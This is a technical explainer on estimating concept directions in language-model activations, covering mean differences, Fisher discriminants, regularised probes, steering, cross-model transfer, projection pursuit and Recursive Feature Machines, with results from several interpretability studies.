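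In real networks, the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant can be almost perpendicular. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares them as predictors of which side wins when instructions conflict, using activations from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Across layers, the cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.022 in absolute value, where 1 means the same line and 0 means perpendicular. If the covariance matrix is invertible, a cosine that small requires the variance along the widest direction to be more than 8,000 times the variance along the narrowest. Logistic regression gave a third direction, with average cosines of 0.069 with the mean difference and 0.296 with the Fisher discriminant. Each direction still predicted the outcome well at its best layer, with accuracy, weighting both classes equally, of 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.97 for the Fisher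 discriminant and 0.92 for logistic regression.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance, as the Fisher discriminant does, also corrects the linear estimator for correlated Gaussian inputs. The choice of direction still depends on the task, because predicting a label from activations is different from describing how activations change with the label. A small example shows how much the resulting directions can differ.

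### Why a useless coordinate can help

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the class means differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Projecting onto the mean difference gives the first coordinate, where the class means are one standard deviation apart. The AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it, is 0.76.

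The inverse of the covariance matrix has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), both divided by 0.36. The Fisher discriminant is therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to unit length. Its AUROC is 0.88, and it puts weight on the second coordinate even though that coordinate has the same distribution in both classes.

The second coordinate helps because it reveals most of the noise in the first. When it is 1 above its average, the first coordinate is typically 0.8 above its own class average, for reasons unrelated to the concept. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes this shared noise. The score x₁ − 0.8x₂ still differs by 1 between the classes, but its variance within a class is only

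1 + 0.64 − 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36.

The standard deviation is 0.6, so the classes are now 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations apart. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is this separation and Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This gives 0.76 for d′ = 1 and 0.88 for d′ = 1.67. For such classes, no other score has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant.

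Someone who read the weights as a list of what encodes the concept would conclude that the second coordinate encodes its absence almost as strongly as the first encodes its presence. They could also overlook a coordinate that does differ between the classes. If the class means differed by (1, 0.8), the Fisher discriminant would be (1, 0), with no weight on the second coordinate even though the classes are 0.8 standard deviations apart on it. If the means differed by (1, 0.5), the second weight would be negative even though the second coordinate is higher, on average, when the concept is present.

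### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and mapped the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a *filter* from a *pattern* in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern gives the strength and sign of that signal in each measurement channel. In their simplest case, one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), since subtracting the second channel from the first leaves the brain signal, but the pattern is (1, 0).

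Haufe and colleagues convert a filter w to its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data. Up to scale, the pattern is Σ_x w, which lists the covariance of each coordinate with the score w·x. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by the within-class covariance gives (0.36, 0). The covariance of all the data also includes the spread between the classes, but this only adds a multiple of (1, 0). The pattern therefore points along the mean difference, as it does for every Fisher discriminant, so subtracting the two class means is a simpler way to find its direction.

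Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction between weights and patterns on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, while a stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable across simulations, so they would have passed a significance test. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 for plain logistic regression. Penalties on the size of the weights raised it to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type. The patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations of at least 0.96 with the true pattern.

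A penalty can thus make the weights look more like the pattern without making them safe to interpret. Haufe and colleagues warn especially about penalties that set most weights to zero, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that appears in many channels.

Probe weights and patterns also differ in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, collected activations from two models while they reasoned step by step. They inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether the answer was correct. They then trained 150 logistic probes to predict these labels, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median cosine between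 a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The probe weights also depended more than the mean difference on which questions were in the training set. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine for the least similar pair among the five was about 0.83 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean difference. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a similar comparison in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Directions from separate parts of the data agreed more for mean differences than for probe weights in all eleven combinations of model and language, although four of the confidence intervals for the gap included zero. The comparison somewhat favoured the mean difference, because the researchers had selected layers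 to maximise its agreement on other topics.

A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, so even a stable one may not isolate the intended concept. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) defines six concepts, each by a change to the prompt. The six mean differences largely shared one direction, which apparently signaled that someone had modified the prompt and accounted for at least 68% of the variation among them in every model. The trained probes were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of 0.05 in the largest Qwen model. This is consistent with six separate concepts, but noisy directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the activations from a control prompt with an irrelevant modification would address the problem more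 directly by removing the shared part.

### Between the two estimators

An analyst need not choose one extreme. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a family of directions that runs from one to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. Along an axis of Σ_W with variance e, the formula divides the mean difference by e + λ. Where e is far above λ, this is almost the full Fisher correction. Where e is far below λ, the divisor is nearly constant, so the correction has little effect. The two-dimensional example gives:

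| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.78, −0.62) | 0.88 |
| 1 | (0.93, −0.37) | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1.00, −0.07) | 0.77 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

The smallest λ is best here because the covariance is known exactly. In practice, analysts must estimate it, often from fewer examples than there are dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker had 1,000 reviews for estimating a sentiment direction, while an activation in LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. Once the two class means are subtracted, 1,000 examples can vary in at most 998 independent directions. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 3,098 others, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

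Adding λI makes the matrix invertible, but a tiny λ is still a bad choice. As λ approaches zero, w_λ approaches the part of Δμ that lies outside the directions in which the training examples vary within their classes. All training examples of a class then have the same score, so the classes look perfectly separated, but new examples do vary along that direction. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and τI, which has the same total variance, have equal weight. Values of λ near τ gave the directions that best separated the classes on new examples.

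Lee, Seo and Lim (*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, 2026) found that this kind of correction also explains much of the apparent advantage of complicated probes. They compared classifiers that detect false statements generated by three language models. A discriminant with a regularised covariance closed about 73% of the gap between one-dimensional and full-dimensional classifiers, so most of the gap came from the difficulty of estimating the covariance rather than from a curved boundary that a single direction would miss. Penalised logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs clearly beat it.

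How the logistic regression direction relates to the family depends on the data. With unlimited data from Gaussian classes of equal covariance, it is the Fisher discriminant. With fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will usually separate the training classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights then grow without limit, and their direction approaches the *maximum-margin separator*, which leaves the widest gap between the closest examples of opposite classes.

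A strong penalty on the squared weights instead keeps the weights close to zero, where the gradient of the log-likelihood is proportional to Δμ, so the direction approaches the mean difference. Increasing the penalty therefore moves logistic regression along its own path from the maximum-margin separator to the mean difference. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose among eight penalties by AUROC on held-out questions. This common procedure selects a good filter, so there is no reason to expect the resulting direction to resemble the pattern.

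### Reading a concept and changing it

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the two-dimensional example, steering along the Fisher discriminant raises the first coordinate but lowers the second by nearly as much. Examples with the concept don't have a lower second coordinate, so this changes the activations in a way that the concept's presence does not. This suggests using the pattern to steer and the filter only to read the concept from activations.

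*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes a similar argument about truth. If a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. The mean difference stays aligned with the truth direction if the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark used the mean difference alone on new kinds of statement, and applied the covariance correction only when the test statements came from the same source as the training statements.

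They tested steering on two LLaMA-2 models with statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They added a direction to the activations at the end of false statements to make the model label them true, and subtracted it at the end of true statements to make the model label them false. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements, or the reverse. With directions from statements about cities, the mean difference had effects of 0.77 on false statements and 0.90 on true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.13 and 0.19 for logistic regression. The mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons across models and sets of true and false training statements, even though the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But its advantage was often small in the 70-billion-parameter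 model. With the city statements, the effects there were 0.58 and 0.89 for the mean difference and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression.

Logistic regression's weaker effect may come partly from smaller interventions. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it raised the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The length of the added vector is therefore the length of the mean difference, Δμ, times the cosine between the probe's direction and Δμ. If the cosine is 0.3, the vector is only 30% as long as the one added along Δμ.

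A strong steering effect also doesn't establish that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed another mean difference, between likely and unlikely endings of nonfactual text. Steering with it had effects of up to 0.70, although probes trained on that text were poor at classifying truth in general. Likely statements about Spanish words are usually true, which may explain the effect.

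### Sadeghi and Becker's comparison

Sadeghi and Becker accounted for unequal pushes by comparing directions at the same level of side effect. They studied instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Truthfulness labels came from reference answers to the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment labels came from 2,000 Yelp reviews. For each model and concept, they computed the mean difference and 13 other directions from the family, then measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model.

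The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". To measure the side effect, they steered the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and computed how much its next-word probabilities changed. They compared the directions by setting the strength of each one to produce the same small change in these probabilities.

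In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best at a λ between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest at a λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference.

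Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. Several directions were often too close to tell apart, so the criterion compares ranges, and in four of the 59 cases the ranges overlapped. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer towards truth at all. In the four cases where rotation could produce the required side effect, the separation also held when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it.

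These results can mostly be explained by assuming that only movement along Δμ changes the behaviour. Another direction's steering effect, as a fraction of Δμ's, is then its cosine with Δμ times the ratio of its permitted push length to Δμ's. At the probe end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the fixed side effect allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those along Δμ. Across the family, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in every case. The prediction was too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so other components of the push must also have had some effect there.

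It is less clear whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on half of the test data had a 27–56% larger effect than the mean difference on the other half. However, the directions came from reviews of up to 120 words, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction gave a clear gain at several layers, but not at the main ones. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, though testing a few values of λ may turn up a stronger direction.

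Sadeghi and Becker also looked for a direction that represents not knowing an answer. They sampled six answers to each of 4,000 factual questions and compared questions a model never answered correctly with questions it answered correctly at least once. Steering along the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the rate rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Among wrong answers that they repeated in at least four of five samples, it rose by only 2 to 5 points. But the best probe steered almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, so the gap between the two methods seen for truthfulness and sentiment was not clear for this concept.

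These results concern directions computed from a formula, and trained logistic probes may behave differently. Side effects were also held equal only for next-word predictions on neutral text, so two directions that match on that measure could still disrupt a task by different amounts.

### Carrying directions between models

The two uses of a direction also require different methods for moving it to another model. Suppose that a linear map M, plus a constant, predicts the activations of model A from those of model B. A probe w for model A then has the score

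w·h_A ≈ w·(Mh_B) + constant = (Mᵀw)·h_B + constant,

so the corresponding probe for model B is Mᵀw. A push in model A is a displacement, so it needs a map in the other direction, from A to B. Sadeghi and Becker fitted both maps on neutral text without concept labels.

For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, while transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. Across six ordered pairs of models and the two concepts, the probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. Probes moved into Gemma using the method for steering directions performed almost at chance.

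This is suggestive evidence that the models are more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. AUROC has a ceiling, which makes losses near the top look small. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the separation d′, and by that measure the count fell from 11 to 9. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral text, so the loss in steering may be partly due to poor maps. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

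### Token position, centring and scale

An analyst must also decide which activation represents a text. Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the punctuation mark ending each statement, after finding that activations around that position influenced whether the model called the statement true. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

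Sadeghi and Becker also take activations from the last token of each text. Scoring every token with the same direction and keeping the highest score reduced the AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. They had fitted the direction only to last-token activations, so this doesn't show that the last token is always best. Averaging activations over the text and refitting the direction to the averages slightly lowered the AUROC for truthfulness, but made no significant difference for sentiment, which is spread throughout a review.

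The choice of layer mattered much less for reading than for steering. From three-eighths of the way through each model onward, the best AUROC for a concept varied by at most 0.04 across layers. Truthfulness in LLaMA was still readable at layer 28, with an AUROC of 0.94, but steering with the mean difference there had only about a fortieth of the effect it had at layer 10.

*Centring* means subtracting the average activation from every example. It leaves the mean difference Δμ and the within-class covariance unchanged, so it affects only the threshold of a probe built from them. But it changes the estimator that averages label times activation. If 60% of examples have the label +1 and the rest have −1, that average without centring equals 0.48Δμ plus 0.2 times the overall mean activation. The overall mean can be much longer than Δμ, in which case the estimate depends little on the concept.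 A logistic probe without a constant term has a similar problem.

The mean difference can be a useless direction when coordinates have very different scales. Suppose that one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean differs by 1 between the classes, while another has a standard deviation of 100 and the same mean in both classes. With 200 examples per class, chance will typically produce a difference of about 10 in the second coordinate. The estimated mean difference is then (1, 10), and the resulting score is almost entirely noise, with an AUROC of about 0.50 on new data. Dividing each entry by that coordinate's variance gives (1, 0.001) and raises the AUROC to 0.76.

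Something similar happens in Gemma 3, which concentrates much of its variance in one coordinate. For this reason, *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of what models' numerical self-ratings measure, divides each coordinate of its mean differences by that coordinate's variance. Without this step, the separation between high and low examples of a concept vanished or changed sign over whole ranges of Gemma's layers. The division is a Fisher correction that ignores correlations, so it would change nothing in the example with a correlation of 0.8. But it needs only one variance per coordinate, which is an advantage with as few training questions as that study had, 20 to 24 per concept.

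Sadeghi and Becker's results also show this problem. Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it still steered the model. They found that a large part of the mean difference contributed to neither reading nor steering. A part like this adds noise to a probe's score but does little harm in steering if the model's output barely responds to it.

Activation scale differs so much between models that regularisation settings do not carry over. The average within-class variance per dimension, τ, was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Setting λ = 1 would therefore mean 100τ in LLaMA, which gives a direction close to the mean difference, and less than a thousandth of τ in Gemma, which is almost no regularisation. A penalty on logistic weights has the same problem unless the analyst first divides each coordinate by its standard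 deviation. This standardisation also affects the direction, because a heavily penalised probe on standardised coordinates approaches the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, rather than the raw mean difference.

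## Estimating several directions

Some labels depend on two directions. Suppose one coordinate of a layer, x₁, tracks whether a review sounds positive, another, x₂, tracks whether its star rating is high, and the label is whether the two agree. The label is the sign of the product x₁x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, flipping both signs changes neither their joint distribution nor the label. Both classes therefore have the same average activation, and every linear probe on x₁ and x₂ has an AUROC of 0.5, even though these two projections determine the label exactly.

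Sliced average variance estimation and the Hessian method can estimate several directions if the analyst keeps more than one eigenvector. Projection pursuit regression and Recursive Feature Machines instead fit a function that predicts the label and get the directions from that function.

### Projection pursuit regression

The model that Friedman and Stuetzle fitted is a sum of m terms,

f(x) = ȳ + g₁(w₁·x) + g₂(w₂·x) + … + g_m(w_m·x),

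where ȳ is the average label and each term has its own direction and its own smooth curve. The algorithm adds one term at a time:

1. Subtract the average label from every label. What remains is the residual.
2. For a candidate direction w, plot the residuals against w·x and fit a smooth curve g. Score w by the share of the residuals' variance that the curve explains.
3. Search for the direction with the highest score.
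4. Subtract g(w·x) from the residuals and repeat steps 2 and 3 to get the next term.
5. Go back over the earlier terms and refit each one to whatever the others leave unexplained. Statisticians call this *backfitting*.
6. Stop when another term no longer reduces the error on held-out data.

The search in step 3 usually alternates between fitting the curve and updating the direction. With the curve fixed, a small change in w changes the prediction for an example by roughly the slope of the curve at that point times the change in w·x. Finding a better w is therefore a weighted least-squares problem, with each example weighted by the square of that slope. The analyst then refits the curve along the new direction and repeats. The search can get stuck at a direction that is only locally best, so running it from several starting directions helps.

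The product y = x₁x₂ shows how the steps work. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let t be the projection onto a direction at angle θ from the x₁ axis. The best curve along that direction is ½ sin(2θ)(t² − 1), which explains ½ sin²(2θ) of the variance. Neither coordinate alone explains any variance, because x₁x₂ has mean zero at every value of x₁ and at every value of x₂. A gradient search that starts exactly on either axis fits a flat curve and stays there, because the gradient of the explained variance is zero. The explained variance is highest at θ = ±45°, where the sum or the difference of the inputs explains half of the variance. If the first term uses the sum, the residual is (1 − s²)/2, where s = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so a second term along the difference explains the other half.

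On noisy data, the training error keeps falling as terms are added, so step 6 uses held-out examples. Because those examples influence the model, an unbiased estimate of its final accuracy requires a third set of examples.

### The same sum as a neural network

A network with one hidden layer is also a sum of functions of single projections. But its neurons all apply the same fixed nonlinear function and are trained together, whereas projection pursuit fits a new curve for each term. A network may therefore need several neurons to represent one term. For example, approximating the curve t²/2 to within 0.05 between −3 and 3 takes seven straight segments, which meet at six kinks. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero contributes one kink, so the network needs six of them, all sharing one direction up to sign. The two curves in x₁x₂ would need about a dozen neurons, although the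 index space has only two dimensions.

An *additive index network* combines the two designs. For each term, the network computes one projection w_j·x and passes it to a small subnetwork, which acts as the curve g_j. Gradient descent trains all the terms together. Since g_j takes a single number as input, an analyst can plot the whole curve, with a bar chart of the weights in w_j beside it. Designers often add penalties that remove unneeded weights or whole terms, and some also require the directions to be perpendicular.

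The plots show the fitted function exactly, but some of their features are arbitrary. Moving a constant from one curve to another doesn't change any prediction, so analysts usually centre each curve at zero. If there are more directions than dimensions in the index space, linear parts can be moved too. For example, with terms along x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, adding a slope of 5 to the third curve and subtracting it from the first two leaves every prediction the same, so a rising curve on one plot may mean very little. The bar charts work best for tables with a few dozen named variables, and with 4,096 unnamed activation coordinates, only the curves are readable.

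### The plane and its many splits

The split of x₁x₂ into a sum term and a difference term is one of infinitely many. For any nonzero numbers a and b,

x₁x₂ = [(ax₁ + bx₂)² − (ax₁ − bx₂)²] / (4ab).

The product x₁x₂ equals [(ax₁ + bx₂)² − (ax₁ − bx₂)²]/(4ab) for any nonzero a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives the familiar version, while a = 2 and b = 1 gives the terms (2x₁ + x₂)² and (2x₁ − x₂)², whose directions are about 53 degrees apart. Any direction in the plane except the two coordinate axes can serve as the first term, with its mirror image as the second. Even the number of terms isn't fixed, since the three-term model ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²] makes the same predictions everywhere as the two-term models.

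The split an analyst gets depends on details unrelated to the function, such as the scale of the inputs. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best first direction becomes x₁ + 2x₂ or x₁ − 2x₂, because the algorithm scores directions by explained variance. An analyst who named the first term "overall positivity" on one dataset might have to rename it on another, even though the relationship between inputs and label is the same.

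This freedom is largest when the curves are quadratic. The function x₁x₂ has the same matrix of second derivatives everywhere, and many pairs of directions can produce that matrix. In contrast, x₁³ + x₂³ has only one split into two terms, up to constants. Its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries 6x₁ and 6x₂ that vary independently from point to point. The same two directions must produce all of these matrices, and only the coordinate axes can.

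An analyst could therefore justify interpreting individual terms by showing that the curves are far from quadratic. But many smooth curves are close to quadratic over the limited range of real data, so other splits will fit almost as well. It is safer to report the plane and draw the predicted label as a contour map over it. That map is the same whichever pair of directions the program returned, apart from a rotation or stretch of the axes.

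### The average gradient outer product

Another way to find the plane is to ask in which directions the prediction changes. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of rates at which f changes as each coordinate of x increases. The *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP, is the d × d matrix

M = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

For any unit vector u, uᵀMu is the average squared rate of change of f along u. If f depends on x only through its index space, moving perpendicular to that space does not change f, so uᵀMu is zero in those directions. The eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues span the index space.

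The function x₁x₂ in d dimensions has gradient (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). In the plane of x₁ and x₂, the outer product of this gradient with itself has rows (x₂², x₁x₂) and (x₁x₂, x₁²). For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the squares average 1 and the product averages 0, so M is the identity on the plane and zero elsewhere. It has two eigenvalues of 1 and d − 2 eigenvalues of 0.

Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is a valid pair of eigenvectors. A program returns only one pair, and with any finite sample, however large, every orientation of that pair is equally likely, even if the analyst knows f exactly. The table shows how the results for the function x₁x₂ change with the input distribution.

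| Gaussian inputs x₁ and x₂ | First projection pursuit direction (variance explained) | AGOP eigenvectors (eigenvalues) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviations 1 and 1 | x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ (50%) | Any perpendicular pair (1 and 1) |
| Correlation 0.5, standard deviations 1 and 1 | x₁ + x₂ (90%) | x₁ + x₂ (1.5), x₁ − x₂ (0.5) |
| Independent, standard deviations 2 and 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ or x₁ − 2x₂ (50%) | x₂ (4), x₁ (1) |

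In the last row, the methods all find the same plane but give different directions within it. The AGOP ranks x₂ first because the product x₁x₂ changes at rate x₁ as x₂ increases, and x₁ is the more variable input.

Since the AGOP averages squares, positive and negative slopes cannot cancel. With a single standard Gaussian projection z, the AGOP's nonzero eigenvalue is 4 for the link z², 27 for z³ and 18 for z³ − 3z. At least one of the linear estimator and the Hessian method fails on each link. The AGOP still misses directions that affect only the spread of the label, because it uses only the average label.

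A linear predictor f(x) = w·x has the AGOP M = wwᵀ, whose top eigenvector is w, and a logistic probe gives the same direction. The AGOP can therefore add something to an ordinary probe only if the fitted function is neither linear nor logistic. Its eigenvectors are filters rather than patterns. For example, when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the top eigenvector of an ideal predictor's AGOP is the Fisher discriminant direction.

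The main difficulty is that f is unknown. Estimating the AGOP requires a fitted function with reasonably accurate gradients, and fitting a flexible function in thousands of dimensions is subject to the curse of dimensionality.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). They observed that if W is the weight matrix of a layer in a trained network, WᵀW is approximately proportional to the network's AGOP with respect to that layer's input. This suggested that other predictors could also learn features by repeatedly computing their own AGOP. The resulting algorithm is the *Recursive Feature Machine* (RFM).

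The usual predictor in an RFM is *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. The version that Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied to language models measures the similarity of inputs x and x′ by

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L),

where L is a bandwidth that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm starts with M equal to the identity and then repeats these steps:

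1. Compute the similarities K between all pairs of training examples, and solve α = (K + μI)⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels and μ is a penalty that limits overfitting.
2. Use f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK_M(x, xᵢ) as the predictor.
3. Compute the gradient of f at every training example, and replace M with the average of their outer products.

Each new M changes how the predictor measures the distance between examples. Suppose that only 2 of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian inputs are relevant. At the start, these two contribute 0.2% of the expected squared distance between two examples, so the predictor compares examples almost entirely by their irrelevant inputs. If M then has eigenvalues of 1 for the relevant directions and 0.01 for the rest, the relevant share rises to 17%. If the smaller eigenvalues fall to 0.0001, the share reaches 95%, and the regression is nearly two-dimensional.

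The same feedback can also suppress relevant directions. The gradient of K_M with respect to x is proportional to M(x − x′), so f cannot change along a direction where M is zero, and later iterations cannot recover that direction. In practice eigenvalues shrink without reaching zero, but a relevant direction that the early fits miss can lose more weight with each iteration. More iterations are not always better, so the number of iterations is another setting to choose on held-out data. Beaglehole and colleagues used eight for most of their tasks.

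*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) shows how the reweighting can affect word vectors in a linear version of the algorithm. It lists the nearest neighbours of several words at steps 1 and 5. At step 1, the neighbours of "reservation" included "lodge", "moose" and "geterrorstate", which looks like a fragment of computer code. By step 5 they included "tribe", "indians" and "tribal". The neighbours of "influx" included "serbia" and "hungarian" at step 1, and "migrants", "migration" and "refugees" at step 5. These are only examples, but one would expect such changes if irrelevant directions were losing weight.

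### RFM probes on language models

Beaglehole and colleagues trained a separate RFM on the last-token activations of every layer, kept one or more top eigenvectors from each, and projected the activations onto them. They trained a final predictor on the projections from all layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, two eigenvectors per layer reduce more than 130,000 activation values to 64 numbers. *Science* published the study in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the study covered 512 concepts, and finding the pattern for a concept and steering with it took under a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training samples.

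The first version of the preprint, from February 2025, compares RFMs with linear methods at detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. One test used question-answering examples from the HaluEval benchmark for both training and testing. Another reused the directions from those examples on HaluEval's more general set of queries. The accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

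| Source of directions / final predictor | Questions, best single layer | Questions, layers combined | Transfer, best single layer | Transfer, layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM / RFM | 91.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
| RFM / linear regression | – | 93.7 | – | 84.6 |
| Linear regression / same | 92.0 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| Logistic regression / same | 92.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |

The RFM's flexibility shows little sign of helping on the original questions. With layers combined, it leads logistic regression by 0.3 percentage points, but each figure varied by about 0.2 points between random splits of the data. With a single layer, it comes last of the three methods.

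On transfer, the RFM reached 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and the logistic probe 71.0%. Linear regression's score is as linear as the logistic probe's, so nonlinearity does not explain most of the 11-point gap between the RFM and the logistic probe. Tuning may explain part of it. Beaglehole and colleagues chose the penalty for linear regression and the penalty and bandwidth for the RFM on validation data, but mostly ran logistic regression with its software's default settings.

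The logistic probe's threshold may also have been badly placed for the new queries. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.244, compared with 0.669 for the RFM. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that the logistic probe caught at most about a quarter of the hallucinations, while the RFM caught more than half. A direction can still rank examples well when the threshold is wrong. AUROC measures this ranking without using a threshold, so it would separate a poor direction from a poor threshold, but the comparison used accuracy and F1.

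Combining layers closes most of the gap. Using linear regression at every stage gave 84.0% on the transfer test, against 84.6% for the best combination with an RFM. That combination used the RFM only to choose one direction per layer, the top eigenvector, and then applied linear regression. Its final score is therefore a weighted sum of activations with a linear decision boundary, as in a linear probe that reads all layers at once. The final predictor in the combined detectors was also trained on labelled examples from the general queries, which gave them some help with the new task.

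Results on other benchmarks were mixed. For harmful requests in AgentHarm, the best single-layer RFM had a higher F1 than linear regression on all three models tested, by 0.03 to 0.18. For ToxicChat, a set of user messages labeled as toxic or not, linear regression had the higher F1 on all three, by 0.05 to 0.08. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the best detector on every hallucination dataset for Llama-3.1-8B included an RFM. However, four of the eight regression-based detectors they compared included one, and two of the test sets had only 50 and 100 examples.

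Transfer within one benchmark is also a fairly easy test. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that much of the performance of leading detectors on another dataset, RAGTruth, came from a spurious correlation. After they controlled for it, these detectors did no better than supervised linear probes, and all the methods were close to random on data from a different distribution. They didn't test Beaglehole and colleagues' detectors, but their finding is a good reason to tune a linear probe properly before trying a more complex method.

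An RFM should have a clear advantage when the label depends on a product or a U-shaped function of the activations, as in the example of reviews and star ratings. The HaluEval results suggest that hallucination, at least as that benchmark labels it, mostly does not depend on the activations in these ways.

### How many directions to keep

It is tempting to plot the eigenvalues of M and keep the directions before a sharp drop. With the exact function this would work, since the eigenvalues outside the index space are zero. An estimated function has some slope in every direction, so the drop may be gradual. A large eigenvalue can also belong to a direction that hardly matters for prediction. Let

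f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂),

with independent standard Gaussian inputs. The second term accounts for only 0.5% of the variance of f, but it oscillates so fast that its average squared slope is 2, compared with 1 for the first term. The top eigenvector is therefore x₂. A predictor that has fitted noise tends to have small, rapid wiggles like these.

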